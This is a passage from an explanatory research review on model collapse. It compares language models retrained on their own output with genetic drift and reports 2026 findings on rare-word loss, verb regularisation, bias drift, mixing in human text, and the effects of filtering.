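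*Words as alleles* proves that when Bayesian learners pass on the frequencies of competing forms, the process is mathematically equivalent to a standard model of genetic drift. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* compares its pattern of loss to a Beta(0.03, 0.03) prior from research on people. With ten examples per step, a learner that samples with this prior moves the average frequency only 0.6% of the way toward one half, so over a few steps its chain would be almost impossible to distinguish from drift.

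### Testing the baseline

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compared this baseline with actual retraining chains. The simplest used a trigram model, which uses word counts to predict each word from the two before it. Training started with text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each step used 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Le tracked what share of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) remained.

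After 12 steps of training on their own output, the Darwin chain kept 20% of them and the Melville chain kept 18%. Drift predicted both figures with no fitted parameter. The largest error at step 12 was 0.007 across all the conditions Le compared with drift, including those with added human text.

That accuracy is impressive but not very surprising, because sampling from word counts is almost exactly what the drift model describes. The result validates the baseline for a counting model but doesn't show that larger language models lose words only by chance.

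OPT-125m, a small transformer from 2022, behaved differently. Le restarted it from its pretrained weights at every step and sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. It kept 75% of the rare words after the first step, compared with the 78% expected from drift. By step 10 it had kept 59%, compared with an expected 33%. The early shortfall suggests that the model copied rare words imperfectly. The later surplus can't come from the text alone. It probably comes from the pretrained weights, which still contain words that have vanished from the chain.

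This surplus is the part of the result that looks most like a prior, because it comes from what the model knew before it saw the chain's text. But it measures only how many words survive, so it can't show whether the model prefers particular tones or values.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measured different things. Le counted surviving words, and words can disappear by chance. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also measured directional changes, which chance can't easily explain in a large sample.

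Its results on rare grammatical constructions fit drift well. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared early, but a construction's frequency correlated at 0.73 with how long it lasted, so rarity could explain about half of the variation in how long constructions lasted.

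The verb forms are better evidence of a preference. The share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and the models began to write "wringed" and eventually "goed". If the continuations were as long as the starting passages, each collection contained 5 to 15 million tokens, so random errors across 200 verbs would largely cancel out. A low temperature can't easily explain the change either, because it makes common forms even more common, and "went" is far more common than "goed".

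The studies seem to disagree about the effect of the pretrained weights. The weights restored rare words in Le's chain but didn't stop LLaMA-2 from writing "goed", even though every step restarted from a model whose training data must have included "went" many times. One possible reason is that LLaMA-2 trained on much more text per step than OPT, which trained on 256,000 tokens, so the new text could override more of what the model learned in pretraining. The sampling settings also differed. Rerunning the LLaMA-2 chains at temperature 1 without a top-p limit, alongside a drift baseline, would help separate these causes.

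#### A shared direction can be an artifact

Even drift in the same direction across models doesn't establish a preference. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight open models on a shared pool of their own text. In five steps, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and all eight models moved in nearly the same direction.

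The cause was a pair of sampling settings that penalise words the text has already used. Without these penalties, the models began at 302 function words per thousand and the rate rose. Someone who saw only the main experiment could easily have concluded that the models shared a tendency toward dense prose.

The same caution applies to social bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies it had written, starting each step from the previous step's weights. They measured how much better the model identified people's occupations for one gender than for the other. When each biography began with 30 tokens of human text, this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five steps. When the prompt instead contained three example biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 at step 2 but fell to 13.5 by step 5. By then the model's score on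 a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement in fairness. The early increases are worrying, but the two methods' results differ too much to identify one endpoint for the model's bias.

### Adding human text

Fresh human text can return words that the chain has lost. In Le's experiments, a modest amount had a large effect:

| Human text at each step | Rare words kept by trigram model, step 12 (Darwin) | Supplied by the human text alone | Rare words kept by OPT-125m, step 10 |
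|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The chain keeps more rare words than the fresh human text supplies at any one step, because restored words usually last for several steps. Suppose the human text supplies 40% of the rare words at each step, and copying preserves 78% of the others that were present in the previous step. The share of rare words present then settles at 0.40/(1 − 0.60 × 0.78), or about 75%.

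Human text can slow a chain without much changing its direction. Liu and Han filled half of the pool with human text in chains where one model otherwise wrote half the text. The models then moved 42% less in five steps, but along almost the same path. The sampling penalties still applied at every step. In a short experiment, a chain with human text could therefore look stable when it is only moving more slowly.

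Results also depend on whether each model inherits the previous model's weights. Le trained OPT-125m on statements about where 2,000 fictional people lived, with 30% fresh text. When nobody moved, models that inherited weights answered 65% of questions correctly, against 19% for models that restarted. When 40% of the people moved at each step, the inheriting models were still correct more often (28% against 12%), but they also gave outdated answers more often (21% against 8%). On research abstracts, inheriting weights made the loss of rare words worse, so neither design preserves more in every case.

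### What a filter selects

Throwing away text at random made almost no difference in either Le's study or *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, but selecting text by some criterion had a large effect. When Le kept the half of OPT's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of the rare words survived ten steps, compared with 57% for a random half. In the trigram chain, a filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them instead of 20%, but the model became worse at predicting human text, apparently because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

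The filter for informative passages preserved compositional structure much better, and a scoring model from a different family gave nearly the same score (0.47 against 0.48). Riis proves a similar result for simple models that predict words from short contexts. If the public record just republishes what these models generate, it loses any structure that a short context can't capture, but that structure can last if publication selects for a quality that requires it.

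A filtered chain's endpoint therefore depends on the filter as well as the model. If an editor always keeps the more hopeful of two drafts, the next model will learn from mostly hopeful text even if the first model wrote hopeful and bleak drafts equally often. As with rewriting chains, a control run with random selection helps separate the filter's effect from the model's.
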